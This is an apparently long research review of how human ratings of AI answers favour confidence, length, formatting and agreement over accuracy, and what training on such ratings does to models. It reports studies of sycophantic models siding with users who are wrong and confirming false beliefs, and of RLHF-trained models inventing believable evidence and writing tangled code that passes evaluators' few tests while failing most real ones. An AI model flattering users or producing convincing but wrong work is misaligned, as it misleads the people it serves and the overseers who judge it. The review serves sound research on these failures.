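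### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone affects what annotators notice. The researchers had five language models write 1,500 answers to requests such as summarizing a news article or explaining how to do something. One version of a hidden instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and uncertain. Separate groups of annotators, hired online, rated the answers' quality from 1 to 5, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

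| Share of answers with a factual error | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious style | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive style | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually had the most. They were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but the pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes looking for errors in a pair of answers.

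Assertive answers also got slightly higher quality scores than answers without a style instruction, and cautious ones got the lowest. Across all the answers, assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. Some of this preference was reasonable, because the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. Hosking and colleagues also point out that people may perceive an answer as more assertive because it is good.

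The error counts are better evidence of a bias than the quality scores, because the researchers' own checks account for changes in content. However, they checked only 300 answers across five styles, so each style's rate comes from about 60 answers. Errors in the assertive answers may also have been harder to find for reasons other than tone.

In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. *Style Over Substance* (2025) similarly found that raters rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

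These results more likely mean that people often don't notice what is false than that they care more about style than truth. Anyone can see a refusal or a grammatical mistake, but finding a factual error takes knowledge or research. In the model, the rater responds to the difference in quality that she can see, which may be much smaller than the real difference. Paying her to care more about accuracy would help only if she could also check it.

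Raters' overall impression of an answer can also affect how accurate they think it is. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. Asking raters to judge accuracy separately from quality therefore doesn't fully separate the two judgments.

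### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a version of the choice model with a separate *β* for each feature, and it correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices in data not used for the fitting.

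Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose. But people also favored truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 percent (a *β* of about 0.24). With an effect of that size, answer A in the example above would be chosen only 44 percent of the time, so agreeing with the user would reduce its disadvantage but not eliminate it.

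Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that argued for a common misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at each wrong answer, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up. Their mistakes are evidence that a good argument can mislead people who don't know a subject. They are not evidence that people reward being agreed with, because the crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves.

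Another complication is that agreeing with a user is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge both how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They applied it to three datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people ask a question and vote between answers from two unnamed models. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

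In the HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5 percent of pairs and less in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both responses agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate. When users made correct factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment.

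The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about moral questions or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred the response that agreed less. Chatbot Arena's voters mostly ask their own questions, and someone who has just described a quarrel with a friend may want to hear that she was right. Annotators who only imagine being the user have less reason to care. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them.

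Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because annotators generally prefer it. They suggest that a model could still learn to agree too broadly, because even if raters reward agreement mostly when users are right, agreement is still correlated with being preferred.

### Length and formatting in public votes

Public arenas provide far more votes than most experiments, and voters usually ask questions for their own purposes. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) added style terms to the arena's ranking model for the length of each answer and its number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. Length had by far the largest association with winning. Once the ranking accounted for these features, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of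 the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They also measured vocabulary variety as the share of distinct words in each stretch of 50 words. The table gives their estimates when they considered all the features together. The last column converts the change in odds into a win rate for a match that would otherwise be even.

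| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of winning | Win rate in an even match |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Lists | +1.7% (could be chance) | 50.4% |

These effects are modest and depend on which features the analysis includes. Bold text raised the odds by 27 percent when Zilinskas and colleagues considered it alone, by 19 percent alongside other formatting, and by 11 percent once they added length and language. Long answers tend to have more bold text, headers and lists, so the data can't clearly show which of these a voter responded to.

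A small effect on each vote can still matter to a ranking. After Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell by 48. A model that puts bold text in every answer has a slight advantage in every match, while random influences on individual votes average out. Similarly, a weak but consistent preference in training data can be easier to learn than a strong but rare one.

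Zilinskas and colleagues compared the style-adjusted rankings with independent benchmarks and did not find that they measured the models' capability better. If voters' taste for style were only a distraction, removing its effect should have brought the rankings closer to those benchmarks. The adjustment may have removed some real quality. The benchmarks may also leave out things that people reasonably want from an answer, such as being pleasant to read.

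### A word that people seemed to prefer

A feature can seem to win votes only because better answers tend to have it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee created an extreme case in *Alignment Tampering* (2026). They trained a small model to write helpful, safe answers that kept using the word "AI" and poor or harmful answers that did not. In a survey, 20 people each read 50 requests and chose the best and worst of the model's four answers to each.

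For 36.05 percent of the 993 usable requests, the best answer contained "AI" and the worst did not, while the reverse was true for 1.31 percent. So when only one of the two contained the word, it was the best answer about 96 percent of the time. People could have been choosing the better answer, but someone who saw only the choices and the words would conclude that they like reading about AI.

Hahm and colleagues didn't give people pairs of answers that differed only in the word, so their survey can't show whether people liked the word, disliked it or didn't care. They did give such pairs to GPT-4.1, which they used as a judge in the rest of the study, and it preferred the version without the word 79.4 percent of the time. When they made both kinds of answer about equally good, GPT-4.1 rejected answers with the word more often than it chose them.

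The same problem affects the estimates from arena votes, because researchers can't observe quality directly. If longer answers are also better in some way that no one measured, the estimated effect of length will include some of the effect of that quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The survey is therefore not evidence that people reward style over correctness, but it is a reason to be careful about drawing that conclusion from other studies. It also suggests that a reward model might learn to favor style from sensible choices.

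### Experts and quick judgments

If people reward style mainly because they can't see errors, experts should reward it less. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well practicing attorneys judge legal work. For each of 30 tasks, such as drafting a clause or analyzing a court order, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys compared some documents in pairs and scored others against a detailed list of criteria.

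The pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9 percent of the time, while the scores matched it 54.2 percent, not much better than chance. The choices also took less time, a median of 1.92 minutes compared with 4.73 for the scores. An expert's quick overall judgment can therefore be more informative than a slow, itemized one.

This result is hard to interpret because about 66 percent of the advantage of pairwise choices was associated with differences in length. The attorneys may have simply chosen the longer document, which was often the one intended to be better, or they may have chosen the document that covered more of the issues, which also made it longer. Despite their expertise, they disagreed with the intended order about a third of the time, though an instruction to write a weaker document may not always have produced one.

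Expertise may need to be specific to help. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts reviewed their disagreements with an AI judge after reading its reasons. Experts judging topics near their specialty switched to the AI's answer more often than experts judging topics deep within it. The second group tended to treat the disagreement as a matter of opinion. The AI may have been right in some of these cases, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. But companies that hire experts to rate answers will often ask them about topics that are only near their specialty.

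Experts and crowdworkers also differ on tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined conversations in which someone replied to a person describing a problem. In 48 percent of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. A typical crowdworker makes this mistake less often than 48 percent of the time, since a single dissenter is enough to count, but some raters evidently accept a dismissive reply as sympathetic because it sounds that way.

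None of these experiments varied how much time people had. The attorneys chose their own pace, so their results don't show what would happen if someone hurried them. Lambert suggests that long answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. To test this, researchers could randomly give raters either one minute or ten, then see whether those with more time favor long answers less.

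### Useful clarity and misleading polish

Many people who build assistants would object to treating style's influence on ratings as an error. Lambert rejects the criticism that RLHF is "just style transfer", arguing that style is inseparable from information and that an answer people enjoy more is worth more to them. A cook can follow numbered steps more easily than a dense paragraph, and bold text can help a reader find the most important warning. A rater who prefers such an answer to a badly organized one with the same facts is choosing the better answer.

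In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific passages with versions that a language model had polished. They tended to prefer the polished versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though many pairs produced no clear preference. Clearer writing is better if it helps people understand the research, but more exciting writing may be worse if it makes an ordinary result sound important.

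Some style features may also indicate quality. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6 percent of answers written in complex language and 25 percent of those in simple language. Raters who trusted complex language would therefore have done slightly better, although trusting an assertive tone would have misled them. The samples were small, so the difference between complex and simple answers could be due to chance. Still, there is no reason to expect all style features to relate to correctness in the same way.

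A study could separate useful clarity from misleading polish by preparing a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each in a plain and a polished version. Raters would first compare correct and incorrect answers in the same style, so a preference for polish itself wouldn't favor either one. Suppose raters choose the correct answer 70 percent of the time when both are plain. If they choose it 80 percent of the time when both are polished, clear writing has helped them see the difference. If they choose it only 60 percent of the time, polish has made the error harder to notice.

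Other raters would compare the incorrect polished answer with the correct plain one. If they choose the polished answer more than half the time, style has outweighed correctness. The researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, because headings might help people find a mistake, while a confident tone might discourage them from looking for one.

Researchers still can't tell from choices alone whether a clearer answer is more useful, so people in a separate group should each use one of the versions to do a task, such as repairing a device or answering questions about a medical leaflet. Raters' preference for the polished version is right if that version also helps people do the task, but harmful if people do worse because they follow its mistakes more readily.

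Steyvers and colleagues' experiment on explanations resembled part of this design. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence without improving their judgment, so on those questions, at least, extra length worked more like polish than clarity. But participants judged one answer at a time, so the experiment did not test whether they would choose a long explanation over a short one.

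## What do users' ratings of deployed assistants track?

Users give an assistant lower ratings for problems they notice, but often rate it well when it has misled or flattered them. This pattern appears in the ratings people give during ordinary use and in experiments on personal advice. Unlike most annotators, these users are judging help with their own affairs.

### Conversations that could mislead the user

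Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. The study considers people disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, a person might be deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about, or write her a public comment that misstates her position.

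A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured *potential* distortion, by checking whether the assistant endorsed doubtful beliefs and whether the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to it. They counted distortion as *actualized* only if the user's messages contained signs of it, such as regret about following the advice or actions based on a false belief. The table combines rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

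| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

A user who regularly asks the assistant whether she is a good person would count as a moderate case. In a severe case, the assistant might confirm a delusion about a government plot. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

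These rates are rough because Claude models classified the conversations. On a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, their labels were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. But a one-level difference can decide whether a conversation counts, because the analysis of ratings included moderate cases but not mild ones.

For that analysis, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations, which users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion were more likely to have a thumbs up than rated conversations overall. This was true across topics, so more generous ratings for personal conversations than for code don't fully explain it.

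The users weren't necessarily wrong to be pleased. In one of the paper's invented examples, a tired user with a report due has not eaten by early afternoon and asks the assistant to just decide what to do. Both sample answers recommend eating and then going back to work. The paper classifies the one that gives firm instructions as disempowering, but not the one that adds that the user knows their own body best and asks what sounds doable. Many people would reasonably prefer the firm instructions.

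An Anthropic reward model also scored the first answer higher. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 such prompts, the share of disempowering answers did not change much. Developers had trained the model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it favored disempowering answers less than users' thumbs-up ratings would suggest.

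### Regret and false belief

When users' own messages showed that distortion had occurred, the share of thumbs-ups depended on the kind of distortion. It was below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice or adopted its moral judgments, which they often regretted, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs.

This is what one would expect if ratings fail when users can't see the error. A man knows something went wrong if his ex-partner blocks him after he sends her a message Claude wrote, but someone who comes to believe his neighbors are spying on him after Claude agreed has no reason to click thumbs down. Some users who acted on false beliefs lost money or damaged relationships, but most who adopted such beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

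However, the comparison is partly circular. The signs of distorted actions and value judgments often included regret, and someone who has just written "I regretted it instantly" is likely to click thumbs down. The signs of false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied people. The classification therefore partly sorted users by satisfaction, which the thumbs ratings also measure. A better test would independently establish which beliefs were false and which messages did harm, then compare the ratings of users who had discovered the error or harm with those of users who had not.

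The contrast may also be based on few conversations. If actualized distortion was as common in rated conversations as in the December sample, half a million of them would include about 240 cases involving beliefs and 90 involving actions.

Even the broader finding about potential distortion doesn't show that users prefer misleading answers to better ones. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so a thumbs-up for a long exchange about a divorce could be for the legal information rather than the verdict on the spouse. No one knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

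Users also choose whether to leave a rating, so ratings can rise even when satisfaction does not. Suppose 80 percent of users are satisfied whether the assistant gives balanced advice or takes their side, and 4 percent of dissatisfied users click thumbs down in either case. If 1 percent of satisfied users click thumbs up after balanced advice, half of the ratings will be positive. If 3 percent do so when the assistant takes their side, because they feel grateful, three-quarters will be positive.

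### What earns a heart

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to add a heart, or "Love reaction", and do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as a training signal partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-ups. For someone with an even chance of staying, 8 percent higher odds means a 52 percent chance. This correlation doesn't show whether the chatbot did users any good.

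Users gave hearts most often when they were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations, or working on personal writing. They tended to give them to encouraging replies, replies that ended warmly, and factual answers they thought were correct.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. It ranked a reply that received a heart above one that did not about 85 percent of the time, but it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Hearts were therefore quite predictable without much information about accuracy. Han and colleagues warn that using the score alone would put too much weight on a narrow quality, mainly positive tone, and recommend adding separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

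They then trained versions of Meta's Llama model with different weights on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 9.7 percent increase in hearts is imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent. The 28 percent increase is much more certain. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

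Because Meta assigned users at random, the extra hearts can be attributed to the changes in the model. Tone is the most likely reason, though Meta did not vary tone alone. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on annotators' choices, so its fall means that annotators would probably have liked the replies less, but the experiment doesn't establish that users were worse off.

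The goodbyes suggest how a reward model can learn the wrong thing from sensible ratings. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. People often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so a heart on a farewell was probably thanks for the help that came before it. The reward model still learned to favor farewells, and in one example the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

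### Advice that takes the user's side

Data from deployed assistants don't show how the same person would have reacted to a different answer, but an experiment can randomly assign people to different answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with advice about personal conflicts. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken their side. This version of GPT-4o predated the flattering update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat.

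The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying stated source | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to use again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

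Participants also had more trust in the approving AI's ability and integrity. In their messages to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval.

In the imagined disputes, the approving replies moved people away from the forum's verdict but still earned higher ratings. People did not seem to notice the bias. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, they described the AI as objective about equally often whether it approved or disapproved of them.

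Ratings also did not track how much a reply influenced people. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply. Those participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher than participants who thought an AI had written it, but the replies swayed both groups about equally. A low rating for AI advice therefore does not show that the person has discounted it.

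In the first experiment, how right people felt and how highly they rated quality depended on whose side the reply took. Whether the reply was warm and informal or neutral and machine-like made no reliable difference, so fluency doesn't explain these results. Tone may matter more for hearts because a heart is a friendly gesture, while a quality rating is a judgment.

The experiments' main weakness is the lack of a neutral assistant. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. The results therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. A person who had behaved well and was scolded was right to rate the assistant lower. The researchers point out that neutrality is hard to achieve, because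 people often took neutral replies as approval.

The gap in ratings was also modest, at 0.46 points or about 9 percent, and the disapproving version still earned roughly 5 out of 7 for quality. People don't simply reject an assistant that finds fault with them, although a small, consistent advantage for flattery could still affect training. The experiments don't show whether feeling right caused the higher ratings, as the third link of the chain would require, or whether people just like agreement.

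The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with the person asking for advice in 51 percent of cases where forum users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined over successive generations of its models but has not disappeared.

### Do students prefer tutors that teach them less?

Kobler and colleagues propose a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion" in education, in which the features students rate highly may be the ones that undermine learning. They argue that smooth conversation removes useful struggle, immediate answers cut reflection short, and constant availability lets students put off work until a deadline.

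Kobler and colleagues compared 400 conversations from tools designed to guide students with 100 from an unrestricted assistant. Students mainly sought answers in 92 percent of the unrestricted conversations and 66.5 percent of the guided ones, yet the unrestricted conversations scored slightly higher on engagement (0.713 compared with 0.692). They call this the inversion, but their engagement score measures things like the number of turns and follow-up questions, not satisfaction. The students were also taking different courses.

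Their separate dataset of students' ratings of ChatGPT doesn't show an inversion either, since that would require a clearly negative correlation. In a sample of 100, satisfaction correlated at −0.02 with how exploratory the student's questions were. The true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.22 and 0.18, so there could be a weak relationship in either direction.

If ratings are unrelated to learning, a developer who chooses the better-rated of two tutors does no better than by tossing a coin. If higher ratings go with less learning, the developer would do better to choose the lower-rated tutor.

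Kobler and colleagues also discuss a trial by Vanzo and colleagues in which 91 percent of students wanted to keep using GPT-4 as a homework tutor. Students' engagement predicted their learning gains, but access to the tutor did not. This again suggests that students can like a tutor that makes little difference to their learning, but it doesn't show an inversion. Deslauriers and colleagues did find an inversion in the physics classes they compared, while Kestin and colleagues' AI tutor raised both learning and engagement. An inversion can therefore happen, but no one has established how often.

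### Failures users can see

Ratings are more informative when users can recognize a failure themselves. Users need no expertise to report that their code doesn't run or that the assistant misunderstood their question. In Han and colleagues' data, a first-day share of thumbs-downs that was ten percentage points higher was associated with 7 percent lower odds that a user stayed.

Users also tell developers when they didn't get what they asked for. Han and colleagues found that people seldom react positively to refusals. As a result, the team's reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. A low rating for a refusal may accurately reflect that the assistant left a request unmet, but it doesn't show whether the assistant should have met it.

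As models improve, users will have fewer visible failures to report. Sharma and colleagues found that potential distortion became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, increasing sharply around June 2025. They could not identify the cause, but suggested that users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or that complaints about basic failures may have become rarer, which would leave other conversations as a larger share of the total.

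Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 300 complaints about obvious failures and 30 cases of potential distortion. If a better model prevents 200 of the failures and those users no longer leave a rating, potential distortion rises from 3 percent of the rated conversations to 3.75 percent. The share of thumbs-ups would rise too, even though potential distortion is just as common across all conversations.

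## What does training on these ratings do to a model?

A model trained on biased ratings can still improve. People who overvalue confident prose usually value correct answers too, so training on their ratings can make a model's answers both more confident and more accurate. Quality falls when the bias is strong and the feature people overvalue tends to come with worse answers. Researchers have produced this decline in experiments, mostly under artificial conditions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT after something similar happened to it.

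### When choosing the best-rated answer lowers quality

Suppose a model writes several answers to a question, and a developer trains it to produce more answers like the one with the highest rating. Write the rating as

rating = *q* + *βf*

where *q* is the answer's quality, *f* is the amount of some feature that raters like, such as polish, and *β* is how heavily they weigh that feature compared with quality. Assume that quality and polish are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and any relationship between them is a straight line. Put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and let *ρ* be their correlation. An answer whose rating is one standard deviation above average then has an expected quality of

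(1 + *βρ*) / √(1 + *β*² + 2*βρ*)

The denominator of this fraction is the standard deviation of the ratings, which is positive. The numerator is the covariance between quality and the rating, which equals 1 from quality plus *βρ* from polish. Selecting more strongly on the ratings therefore raises expected quality if 1 + *βρ* is positive and lowers it if 1 + *βρ* is negative.

If raters weigh polish twice as heavily as quality, *β* is 2. Then 1 + *βρ* is 1 if polish and quality are unrelated, and −0.2 if their correlation *ρ* is −0.6. The table gives the expected quality of the answer these raters rate highest, in standard deviations above the average answer.

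| Answers to choose from | Raters judge quality alone | *β* = 2, *ρ* = 0 | *β* = 2, *ρ* = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.46 | −0.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.79 | −0.22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | −0.31 |

When polish and quality are unrelated, selecting by these heavily biased raters' scores still improves the answers, though less than half as much as selecting by unbiased raters' scores would. When polish and quality have a correlation of −0.6, the answers get worse as the developer selects more strictly, while their ratings keep rising.

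A correlation can't be lower than −1, so quality can fall only if *β*, the weight raters put on style relative to *actual* quality, is above 1. This can happen even when style effects are small, as most were in arena votes, because a rater who can't see factual errors gives accuracy almost no weight. A mild preference for confidence can then produce a large *β*. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers may have been in this position, since they marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most.

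The answers must also differ in quality for selection to improve them. If the standard deviation of quality is *s* instead of 1, selection raises quality only when *s* + *βρ* is positive. On a question the model cannot answer, *s* is close to zero, so selection mainly changes style, and even a slight negative correlation is enough to lower quality.

The formula describes choosing among answers that a model already writes, but training changes the model, so the correlation and the spread of quality can change too. The formula also compares the chosen answers with average ones, not with those that a better rating would have selected. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, for example, Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness scores were generally positively correlated. Yet when they put the most weight on hearts, helpfulness was 16 percent lower than in a version trained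 for helpfulness and safety alone. They explain that effort spent on hearts leaves less for other goals.

### When agreement spreads

Agreement with the user has no fixed correlation with quality, since it depends on whether the user is right. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases agreement with false beliefs, without assuming bell curves. Let *g* be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, let *r* be the reward model's score, and let *t* be how strongly training favors high scores. In an idealized version of RLHF,

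agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(*g*, *e*^(*tr*)) / E[*e*^(*tr*)]

where the covariance and the average, E, are over the answers the model gave before training. When training is gentle, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones. When it is strong, *e*^(*tr*) gives so much weight to the top scores that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can decide the outcome. The change is also small if the model almost never agreed with the false belief beforehand, because training has little to amplify.

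Whether agreeing answers score higher depends on how strongly raters prefer them, as well as how often. Suppose raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one in ten pairs. In nine pairs, 55 percent of raters choose the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 5 percent do. The average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are then about −0.11, so a reward model that fits these choices perfectly will give correcting answers the higher average score. The near-unanimous rejection of one falsehood outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine pairs.

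Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so the same reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the question.

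Every question in this test included a mistaken user, so the percentages don't show how often agreement is preferred in ordinary use. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when users rate the answers to their own questions, because a user with a misconception will favor the answer that repeats it. They didn't test this, but it fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that preferred responses in Chatbot Arena often sided with users who were wrong about moral questions or relationships.

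### Mistakes that became harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human judgments makes a model's mistakes more convincing. Their paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025 and has often been cited for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, the model had to write a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

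Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the reading task twice, each time with a different reward model. One predicted people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other predicted votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a small coding model for passing the two easiest tests. This approximated what people check, since evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

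They then had people judge the answers the model gave before and after training to 250 questions per task. The 35 evaluators on the reading task were experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes per answer. The 10 on the programming task were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

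| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The last row shows the false-positive rate, which covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase of 18 to 24 points means that its wrong answers had become more convincing. Evaluators were no less careful with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, at 558 seconds compared with 540.

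On the reading task, the trained models invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. As with fluent text, the arguments became easier to follow without becoming truer. On the programming task, the wrong programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. Training on a flawed check favors whatever passes it, which may not be fluent output. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27 percent of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58 percent of the full set.

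Wen and colleagues also ran the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well, so evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and marked themselves as unsure. A company that judged this model by approval alone could have missed the improvement in correctness.

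### What the model and the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious faults in the code for this work, which they had wanted to build on. During training on the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. Neither reward model received the passage, only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could score whether an argument sounded right but not whether it matched the story.

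Under the selection formula, training rewarded mainly persuasiveness, because the answers had little room to vary in quality and quality had almost no weight in the rating. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The model had learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

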